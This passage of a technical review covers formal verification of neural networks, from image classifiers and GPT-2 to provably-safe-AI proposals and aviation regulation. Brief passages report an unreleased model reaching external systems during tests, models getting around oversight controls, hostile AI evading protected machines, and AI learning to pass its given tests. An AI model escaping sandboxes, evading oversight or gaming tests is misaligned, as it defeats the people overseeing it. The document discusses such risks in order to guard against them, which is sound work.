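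Image generators usually end in S-shaped functions, which many verifiers handled poorly. The researchers bounded these functions with straight lines. When a counterexample turned out to be false, they tightened the bounds, as Pulina and Tacchella had done with their boxes, but only near that counterexample.

The table gives the number of images, out of 100 that the classifier labelled correctly, for which they completed a proof within 20 minutes.

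| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The fall from 76 to 4 for slanted digits may partly reflect proofs that ran out of time, so the other 96 digits do not necessarily have counterexamples at δ = 0.2. The amount of slant at δ = 0.2 is also unclear, because the scale depends on the generator and the image. δ has no fixed value in degrees, and the same δ can mean a mild change in one row of the table and a severe one in another. These results therefore do not give an engineer a guarantee for a stated thickness of fog. The Marabou team later proposed slanted digits as a competition benchmark.

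Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the generator is faithful. They cite a theorem that a well-trained generator of this type can probably produce something close to each real change, but they warn that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. They recommend that people inspect the generated images and the counterexamples. The fault is in the generator if a counterexample looks odd and in the classifier if it looks plausible. A successful proof produces no image to inspect, so developers need to check the generator separately.

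*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) guarantees a classifier's accuracy on any collection of data within a set distance of the original, without using a learned generator. Someone must choose that distance in advance, and according to the paper, fixed distances may not suit changes such as weather or facial expressions.

### Monotonicity and fairness

Specifications come closer to what people mean when the inputs are named quantities instead of pixels. Monotonicity is the clearest case:

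if x1 ≤ x2, then f(x1) ≤ f(x2)

Seshia, Desai and colleagues give the example of a bank's network, which should not reject one applicant and accept another who earns less but is otherwise identical. The formula expresses this requirement directly, and anyone who reads a counterexample can see what is wrong with it. The competition includes similar properties for networks that estimate the size of a database query's result or choose the quality of streamed video. Collins Aerospace contributed a similar property for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, but it covers only shifts of 5% to 20% from chosen data points.

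A clearly stated property may still be the wrong one to verify. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) says it is unclear how good or relevant the competition's expert-written properties are, including those for video streaming. It proposes deriving specifications from existing algorithms for the same task instead. This relies less on one expert's judgement, but any mistake the algorithms share could become part of the specification.

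Fairness has several competing definitions, and each needs something that the network cannot supply:

- Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions. It has the same form as local robustness, but somebody must decide which people count as similar.
- Demographic parity requires the same chance of approval whatever an applicant's sex or ethnicity, for example. The chance depends on who applies, so a verifier needs a description of the applicants as well as the network.
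- Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for a person if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different.

A verifier could check a simple version of the last definition by changing only the entry for sex. A network that never receives this entry would pass automatically, even if it relied on a job title that largely reveals a person's sex. The full definition uses a causal model of how a person's other details would have differed if their sex had been different, so the proof is only as reliable as that model.

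### Checking the assumptions in use

Engineers can also have the machine check, while it runs, whether the proof's assumptions still hold. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed finding assumptions about the surroundings that are enough to guarantee safety and that the machine can monitor efficiently. Ideally these assumptions would be as weak as possible, so that they rarely fail. In practice, engineers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to measure or to explain to an operator, and these would fail more often and raise more alarms.

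How well a monitor can check whether a proof applies depends on the inputs. The Airbus team's collision-avoidance design has an exact monitor, because a module can compare a few numbers with a list of input regions where the property is unproven. There is no equivalent check for whether a new image is like those in the proof. Activation patterns partly solve this, since a computer can check which neurons are active each time it runs the network. In the digit experiment, such a monitor would have confirmed that the proof applied to 84% of the 1s and raised an alarm for the rest. A taxiing aircraft could search for the generated image closest to each camera image, but the search would have to finish before the next steering command, and a close match would not prove that the controller reacts the same way to both images.

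Monitors can also reveal mistakes in the original model. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space. Researchers wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as the choice of grasping point and the force applied, and tested the system in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. This is good evidence that monitors can catch problems someone has thought to describe, but weaker evidence that they can catch unexpected ones.

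An alarm is useful only if the machine can then do something safe. In another project in the workshop report, a mine-inspection drone has to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs another controller that can take over.

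## Language models and the dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Unlike the quantities that describe two converging aircraft, the things a person might ask a language model cannot all be listed. Researchers have nevertheless proved some narrow properties of small text-processing models since 2020. Some AI safety researchers want far stronger guarantees for far more capable systems, but critics doubt that anyone can provide them.

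### Why text models are hard to bound

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention heads then pass information between tokens. To decide how much one token should take from another, a head calculates a list of numbers from each, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

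weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The products cause trouble because both factors vary with the input. Suppose q and k each range over [−1, 1]. For any t from −1 to 1, this linear bound is valid:

q·k ≤ 1 + t(q − k)

At q = k = 0 the product is 0, but the bound is 1 for every t. No linear upper bound can be lower there, because the product is 1 at both q = k = 1 and q = k = −1, and q = k = 0 is halfway between those points. Each score sums many such products, so the errors accumulate. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds for these sums, with parameters that, like t, a verifier can adjust.

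### From text classifiers to GPT-2

In 2020 Shi and four colleagues, two of whom had helped develop CROWN, extended linear bounds to transformers. A year later Bonaert and three colleagues used zonotopes instead. Their tool, DeepT, proved robustness for radii on average 28 times larger than the best earlier method did. It also produced the first proofs for long texts in which an attacker may replace each word with any of its synonyms. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) also uses zonotopes.

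In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhen Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate kind of zonotope to GPT-2 small, an older language model with 124 million parameters. They know of no earlier work that verified the final output of a model that size. They let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε, with ε usually between 0.0005 and 0.002.

These regions have a radius ε of 0.001 to 0.002, which by the researchers' calibration is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. A proof at that radius therefore does not cover a sentence with even one word changed.

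The results for the whole model are also weaker than strict proofs. To handle many layers, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and adds a margin for the error. The researchers estimated that error by sampling, because a guaranteed limit would have been much looser. Sampling can miss the largest error, so they multiplied the estimate by 1.5 or 2 for safety. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, but this does not rule one out.

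The proofs about attention in the first layer need no sampling. Softmax gives the largest weight to the token with the highest score, so a proof that one token always gets the most attention can ignore softmax and compare scores. Two tokens' scores depend on the same embeddings, so bounding each score separately would be too loose, and the method bounds their difference directly. Other proofs about how much attention a token receives use the fact that the weights add up to 1. If two of three tokens can receive at most 0.3 and 0.2, the third must receive at least 0.5.

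Zhang and colleagues compared scores in this way for two heads that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated names. On 60 unaltered sentences, one head attended to the repeated name every time and the other did so in 36. At ε = 0.0005, they could prove that the first head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the second head in only one. Single examples had not shown this large difference between the two heads. At ε = 0.002, the proofs failed for both.

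The method certified 41.1% of cases on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, while attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

In the same month, two other researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Ladner and Althoff (2026), wrote in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They wanted regions large enough to contain real synonyms, and they had to treat each layer of GPT-2 separately. Their finding is compatible with the other paper, which covered the whole model only with tiny regions and a sampled error margin.

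Ladner and Althoff also attacked open models of up to about 2 billion parameters, roughly 16 times the size of GPT-2 small, but did not verify them end to end. Developers of the leading commercial models generally keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the full gap in size between those models and the ones that have been verified. The obstacle to verifying larger models is the amount of computation required, not undecidability.

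### Shorter proofs from understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, gives a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs, whereas local robustness concerns only the inputs near a given one. The models were one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers.

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, for example, that takes 64^4, or about 17 million, runs, and each extra position multiplies the total by 64. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output, can reduce this work. If a researcher finds that the attention head gives larger numbers higher scores and then copies the number with the most attention to the output, the proof can check these two steps separately. It then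 needs to check only 2,016 pairs of different numbers for the first step and 64 numbers for the second, plus some work to limit the errors.

Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the model, and found that more understanding allowed shorter computations. A guaranteed accuracy closer to the true accuracy also indicated a more faithful explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case limit. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will be weak.

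The method has so far worked best on the part of the model that decides where to attend. Gross and colleagues could only slightly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies. They also found a problem that would get worse in larger models. An explanation leaves out small, patternless parts of the weights, and a worst-case proof has to cover the case where they all shift the output towards the wrong answer at once. If 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction, the proof must allow for a shift of 10, although the typical shift would be about 1 if the directions were random. The researchers suggest replacing the worst-case proof with an estimate of typical behaviour, but this would no longer rule out every failure.

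### Behaviours that have no formula

Finding the largest number has an exact definition that would suit a model of any size. Honesty, refusal of dangerous requests and staying within authorised scope have no agreed definition over tokens. That would be just as true of a model with a thousand parameters, so faster verifiers cannot solve this problem. A researcher can write formulas for small parts of each behaviour:

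| Desired behaviour | Part that has a formula | What the formula misses |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Never answers "no" to a listed question about being a machine | Every other false or misleading statement |
| Refusal | Never produces a text on a list of dangerous instructions | The same instructions in other words, or spread over several replies |
| Authorised scope | Never sends a command to a server outside a list | Misuse of a server on the list |

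Whether an answer is acceptable often depends on more than its words. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that a true statement or an authentic photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. A definition of honesty would therefore have to cover the context and probably the reader. A researcher could train a second network to judge answers and use its output as the condition to prove. This would give a formula to verify, but any proof would inherit the judge's mistakes.

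Interpretability might provide better conditions by connecting a model's internal activity to concepts. Researchers often train a simpler stand-in for part of a model. Its active neurons, called features, have labels that people can read. A rule might then require the model to refuse whenever a feature for growing pathogens is active. Ladner and Althoff show how such a rule can fail with an example in which a sentence about a "culture" activates features about pathogens, but a version with synonyms activates features about workplaces. An auditor relying on the features would block the first sentence and allow the second.

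They measured the effect by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. With one type of stand-in, in the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, about eight or nine of the 20 stayed the same when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about two when the whole sentence was rephrased. This was partly because GPT-2 itself responded to the new wording, with its prediction of the next token changing for 21% of the one-word replacements. When Ladner and Althoff trained a stand-in with verification in mind, the proven limit on how much it could differ from GPT-2 fell by about 90% at the layer they tested. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 features that the feature would stay among the most active.

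### The case for guarantees

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the most ambitious case for proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Omohundro expects society to face much more powerful adversaries within a decade, including AI systems. He considers formal proof the only practical way to be sure infrastructure will withstand them.

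Much of their case depends on choosing what to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted a Python program from the network that did the same task. His group then used the programming language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The proof applies to the extracted program, so a user would have to run that program instead of the network to get the guarantee. Tegmark calls addition a toy example, but he wants the law to forbid AGI without quantitative safety limits, as it forbids drugs without them.

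David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts, which a system that schedules power stations can illustrate:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the power stations, it would cover demand, weather and the capacity of each line.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance that the chance of a blackout this year stays below one in 10,000.
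- The verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

In one version of the scheme, a "gatekeeper" allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof. The gatekeeper never has to analyse the billions of weights that produced the action. An untrusted AI can find a plan and a proof, and a small trusted program can check the result. This answers the objection that language models are too large to verify, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

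### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, appointed Dalrymple to direct a programme to try the idea. The programme, *Safeguarded AI*, has £59 million in backing, according to ARIA's page on it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

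ARIA had set aside £18 million of the money for a team that would train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In November 2025 it cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the needed skills without the programme's help, and thought that probably no applicant would have succeeded.

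By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann. Her revised statement of its aims, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

One change reflects faster progress in AI and the other a judgement about politics, so neither is evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. But the programme no longer depends on persuading the world to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, the part of the plan that would have constrained the most capable systems. Its possible later applications still include power grids and clinical trials.

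Ammann also notes that once machines write and check the proofs, people will still have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so they will need to examine those more carefully. Better tools will not remove this difficulty, but part of the programme aims to help people with it, for example by showing them surprising cases that a draft specification would allow.

### Objections and replies

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where harm happens. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis he cites, programming and software failures make up only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission.

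In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have tested models that they can express in formal languages. Another commenter objected that nobody has derived even the freezing of water from the basic laws without relying on experiments. This part of Omohundro's reply is weak because known laws do not provide a model that a computer can use. His stronger point is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones, as chip designers do and as the builders of the aircraft system that combines a neural network with a lookup table did.

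A guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall limit is then about 1%, and a better proof cannot bring it below 1%. Ammann's programme includes monitors that would compare the model with incoming observations, which can reduce the risk if they raise an alarm in time.

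The modelling problem is harder in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a proof could show that the risk of harm from a DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

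A commenter on Dickson's essay says he attacks a harder goal than the one proposed. The proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is a fair defence of the narrow goal, which requires little more than software that compares each order with a list. It doesn't defend the broader goal, which Dickson took from the proposal itself, because a machine that blocks every listed pathogen could still make a harmful sequence that nobody has listed.

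Human behaviour raises similar difficulties. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, a verifier would need a model of everyone who might read or repeat it. Dickson adds that the model would need data about its starting point. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Omohundro replies that he aims to protect infrastructure from attack, which requires no model of a brain. But he also wants social institutions that resist manipulation, which would require someone to define manipulation.

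Even a correct proof about software assumes that the hardware works as described. Dickson notes that a short circuit or a faulty transistor could still have made the Mars lander fail. Supporters of provable safety propose chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, or that stop working outside a permitted place or after a set time. Such chips would make cheating harder, but a tamper sensor is also a physical device, and its guarantee covers only the kinds of attack its designers considered. Anyone who relies on a proof also needs evidence that the machine runs the verified system. Ammann lists obtaining this evidence as an open problem and suggests that cryptography could help.

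A hostile AI could also avoid the protected machines. When a commenter raised this, Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that infrastructure exists the most dangerous. This is a serious concession, because building it would take worldwide cooperation as well as mathematics.

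Events have favoured the supporters of guarantees on one point. Dickson expected that AI would not greatly help formal modelling until it was too late. But ARIA changed its plans because AI progressed faster than it had expected, and it now counts on AI agents to write proofs at a scale people never could. This progress makes proofs easier to produce, but it has done much less to provide the world models that Dickson thinks are missing.

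### Proofs about the software around a model

Ordinary programs are much easier to specify than language models. An engineer can require that a program never reads past the end of a list, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. About a decade ago, DARPA's HACMS programme tested the value of proving such properties. Its verified components, such as the small operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA hopes that AI can make similar work faster and cheaper. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

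The same methods apply to code that an AI writes. *AGDecode* (2026) checks code with the solver Z3 while a language model is still producing it. In one test, the researchers removed a line that checked an array before the program used it. The tool then blocked the bracket that the model would have used to read from the array. Checking after every token can be too slow, so when Z3 runs out of time, the tool provisionally accepts the token. If a later check fails, it goes back and makes the model try again. Checking at the end of each statement is often more practical.

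A successful check proves something only about that piece of code, and the model may still write something dangerous next time. The proof holds regardless of the model's size or why it wrote the code. The same would be true of a proof about Vibecheck, the competition verifier that researchers built with an AI assistant. Dalrymple adds that proofs are harder to game than tests, because an AI in training can learn to pass the particular tests it is given, while a proof has to cover every case.

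Verified code can still harm other systems. Another commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect. Defenders can avoid the problem by verifying the database instead, since its owner can state what it must never do. This is a good argument for ARIA's decision to start with the likely targets of attacks.

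Software around a model can also enforce some of what the model cannot guarantee. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. If the sandbox's code is correct, a model inside it cannot contact a forbidden server, however the model behaves. Proving this does not require a definition of honesty or intent, but the proof gives no protection against a harmful message sent through a permitted channel. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly welcomes verified software for similar reasons, but rejects it as a substitute for work on the safety of the models. The speaker thinks developers who accepted only verified tools in place of general-purpose AI would lose out to competitors.

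### What developers rely on instead

AI companies manage the risks of their most capable models mainly through tests, safeguards and internal rules. Many have published policies on when they will test a model for dangerous abilities and how they will respond. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks from models the company has released. It also covers some models in internal use, because these might get around the controls meant to oversee them.

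Such controls can fail in ways that a proof about the surrounding software might prevent. In August 2026 OpenAI said an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company responded by tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. A proof about a sandbox could have helped only if its specification covered the route the model took.

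Some researchers want developers to combine their evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer could use a proof to support the claim that a model cannot leave its sandbox, and test results to support the claim that it refuses dangerous requests. The argument would still have to explain why the sandbox's specification covers the escape routes that matter, and why the tests resemble the requests users will make.

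## What regulators and standards bodies accept as evidence

Before a new aircraft design can carry passengers, a regulator such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve it and judge whether the manufacturer's safety argument is good enough. Neither requires a formal proof about a neural network. EASA regards such proofs as one possible kind of evidence, but a search of public documents found no product whose approval relied on one.

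### Why networks do not fit the usual software rules

Manufacturers can already use proofs to get ordinary aircraft software approved, though they can also rely on tests and reviews. The main standard for aircraft software is ED-12C, written by EUROCAE, a European organisation that sets standards for aviation equipment. EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) explains how the objectives of ED-12C change when a manufacturer uses formal methods.

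In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer, who works at the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explained why neural networks do not fit these rules. Testers of critical software normally have to show that their tests run every part of the code, because a part that no test reaches may indicate a missing test or unneeded code. But a network typically uses all its weights on every input, so a few tests can run all the code and still reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. Developers must also trace each part of the code to a requirement, which they cannot do for a single weight.

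Cofer's main concern is therefore how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. He divides the problem into three parts:

- Generalisation is how the network responds to new inputs that fall between the training examples.
- Stability is whether a small disturbance to a training example can cause a large change in the output.
- Robustness is how the network responds near the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

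These terms can mislead people who know the verification literature. Cofer's "stability" is close to what that literature calls local robustness. His "robustness" concerns unusual inputs, which a proof about small changes to ordinary inputs does not cover.

### The ForMuLA study

EASA and Collins published a joint study, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), in April 2023. They tested formal methods on an industrial neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so the network has no part in flying the aircraft.

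Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, explain how Collins researchers verified it. The network's input is a series of condition indicators, which are measurements of wear over a period of time. For a test point x, stability has this form:

if every value in x′ is within ε of its value in x, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

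The output is a length of time rather than a label, so engineers must decide how large an error δ they can accept. The researchers also checked monotonicity, meaning that stronger signs of wear should not lengthen the estimated time. They defined it by how an indicator develops over the whole period, not by a single reading.

In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) turned the problem into a test for other researchers, and the annual verification competition adopted it. The competition version also includes if-then rules, which require the estimate to stay within a stated range whenever the indicators are within stated ranges. These rules are closer to what an engineer would write because they do not depend on a particular test point.

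The original requirements apply to every bearing the network might assess. Existing verifiers could not check such broad properties efficiently, so Kirov and colleagues replaced them with local properties around the points in their test data. They checked these by combining abstract interpretation with simulations that search for counterexamples. A bearing that wears in an unfamiliar way may produce data outside all the regions they checked. A regulator would most need to know how well the local properties represent the original requirements, but Kirov and colleagues left that calculation to future work.

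EASA concluded from ForMuLA that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its main certification objectives. It also found that the tools need to handle larger networks and more inputs. The researchers used proofs alongside other evidence, including statistical checks of the quality of the data.

When EASA announced the study, it called some formal methods "efficient means of compliance", where a means of compliance is a way to show that a product meets a requirement. But the study recommends no particular method or tool. Collins had a commercial interest in the result, since Cofer's list of goals includes "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". EASA's participation makes the conclusion more credible, but the study did not lead to the approval of a product.

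### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA has published guidance in stages and has begun to turn it into rules. Its March 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). In June 2026 it proposed a new version that also covers systems with little or no human involvement (Level 3), reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). EASA accepted comments on the proposal until 12 August.

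EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation, so manufacturers do not yet have final European rules.

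In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) described the evidence it expects from developers. They should define the system's requirements and operating conditions, verify the system, test its robustness, show that the data represent those conditions, and monitor the system in use. The paper doesn't mention formal proof, but this is only weak evidence of EASA's position because the paper is a short overview and "verification" can include proof.

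*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but has no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. Formal proof is therefore permitted but not required, and a developer who uses it has to persuade EASA that the proof meets the objective.

That would probably include showing that the verifier is reliable. EASA proposes that companies using AI-based tools for safety work may not need to qualify a tool (demonstrate its reliability to the authority) if they independently check all its output. Neural-network verifiers are not usually AI-based, but the same reasoning applies to them. A verifier would be easier to defend if a separate program could check its proofs.

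EASA also managed a research project on this evidence, called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). Its partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which develops software for analysing AI. EASA lists three test cases: transcribing air traffic control conversations, collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, and inspecting aircraft from images. Collision avoidance suits formal proof far better than the other two because its inputs are a few named quantities.

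### The joint industry standard and the FAA

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, are developing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft. Its European number is ED-324 and its SAE number is ARP6983. It was still unpublished in 2025. Cofer outlined an earlier draft in 2023, when the committee was calling it AS6983:

1. Developers define the operating conditions, collect data that represent them, and train the model to a performance target.
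2. They verify the trained model's generalisation, stability and robustness.
3. They write the aircraft version of the model using ordinary software methods.
4. They show that this version keeps the trained model's properties on the aircraft's hardware.

A proof about a network would mainly support step 2. Step 4 addresses the rounding problem that Jia and Rinard exposed.

Cofer also proposed matching the evidence to the network's complexity and the consequences of failure. These are his suggestions, not the text of the standard.

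| Type of network | Evidence Cofer suggested | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Any network whose failure has only minor effects | Ordinary testing, plus details of the operating conditions, data and basic design | Not needed |
| A network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, even if failure could be catastrophic | The full learning process, with reasons to believe there is no unintended behaviour | One option, alongside other mathematical reasoning or very dense data |
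| A complex network, such as one that reads camera images | The same full process | Could not yet meet the objectives |

In the middle row, exhaustive testing is an alternative to formal proof. A network with five inputs that can each take 100 values has 10 billion input combinations, and a computer that runs the network a million times a second can check them all in less than three hours. This doesn't test the values between those points, but Cofer notes that some simple systems can round their inputs to tested values, as Bak and Tran did with ACAS Xu. A proof is more useful when there are too many combinations to test or when rounding makes the advice too crude.

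The FAA is at an earlier stage than EASA. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing methods and does not require formal proof for approval. The roadmap separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. The proofs described here apply only to fixed networks, since any change to the weights can invalidate them.

The FAA has also sponsored research on other ways to organise the evidence. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) explores one based on "overarching properties". A developer would have to show that the stated behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as stated, and that anything extra does no unacceptable harm. A formal proof mainly helps with the second, and could help with the third only if someone had written a specification for the harmful behaviour. The FAA published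 this work to share information, so it is not a policy on what the agency will accept.

NASA (2024) lists formal methods among the kinds of evidence for machine-learned aircraft components but does not specify how much evidence would be enough. NASA does not approve civil aircraft.

### ISO standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard that deals most directly with neural-network verification. It sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess robustness. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is much broader and covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so neither by itself makes formal proof a condition of selling a product.

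Such standards can still influence regulators. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) describes an effort to align EASA's terms with ISO/IEC 24029 and treats empirical, statistical and formal methods as alternatives for assessing robustness. If regulators and researchers used the same definitions, a developer could more easily turn a competition-style specification into evidence for approval.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, and its cybersecurity provisions cover attacks that use adversarial examples. It does not set a perturbation radius or a minimum certified accuracy, or require formal proof. A developer cannot tell from the Act alone whether a certified accuracy of 35% at a radius of 8/255 would be adequate. The European Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write more detailed standards, including one on robustness.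 If the Commission adopts such a standard for use with the Act, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. The drafters therefore have considerable influence over whether companies have a reason to use verifiers.

These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

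Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation safety law instead of applying all the high-risk duties to aviation directly. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. EASA's final rules will therefore matter more to an aircraft manufacturer than the Act's general wording.

### The nearest cases to a certified product

There is no public example of a company using verification to obtain approval, but undisclosed cases may exist, since manufacturers usually keep the details of their applications confidential. Cofer's analysis suggests why such cases would be rare. Networks for low-risk tasks don't need a proof, and complex vision networks are too hard to verify. Simple networks for high-risk tasks suit verification best, but engineers often have an established alternative, such as the lookup tables in the standardised ACAS Xu, and would use a network mainly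 to save memory or computing time.

Boeing has come closer than most companies to using verification on its own systems. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing used a verifier called Venus to analyse two of the company's neural-network systems. They looked for conditions in which the systems could operate safely and for counterexamples where safety could not be guaranteed. They concluded that verification was practical for these systems, but this does not show that a regulator approved either one.

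Collins and Boeing researchers later used the verifier Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network. Cofer reports that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance the researchers considered. Marabou found this unintended behaviour, which matters to a pilot, but correcting it still required changing the network or its training.

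In the wider Collins and Boeing demonstration, a separate program predicted where both aircraft would go under the network's plan and under a backup plan, then chose one of the plans. The researchers also tested this arrangement with a deliberately faulty network. Such an arrangement can keep an aircraft safe even when nobody can prove that the network is safe.

*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* applies abstract interpretation to networks that replace slower calculations of an aircraft's stopping distance. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), at Thales and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used Marabou to check the local robustness of networks that detect faults in satellites. Satellites are hard to repair after launch, so there is a strong case for checking such networks beforehand, even when no regulator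 requires a proof.
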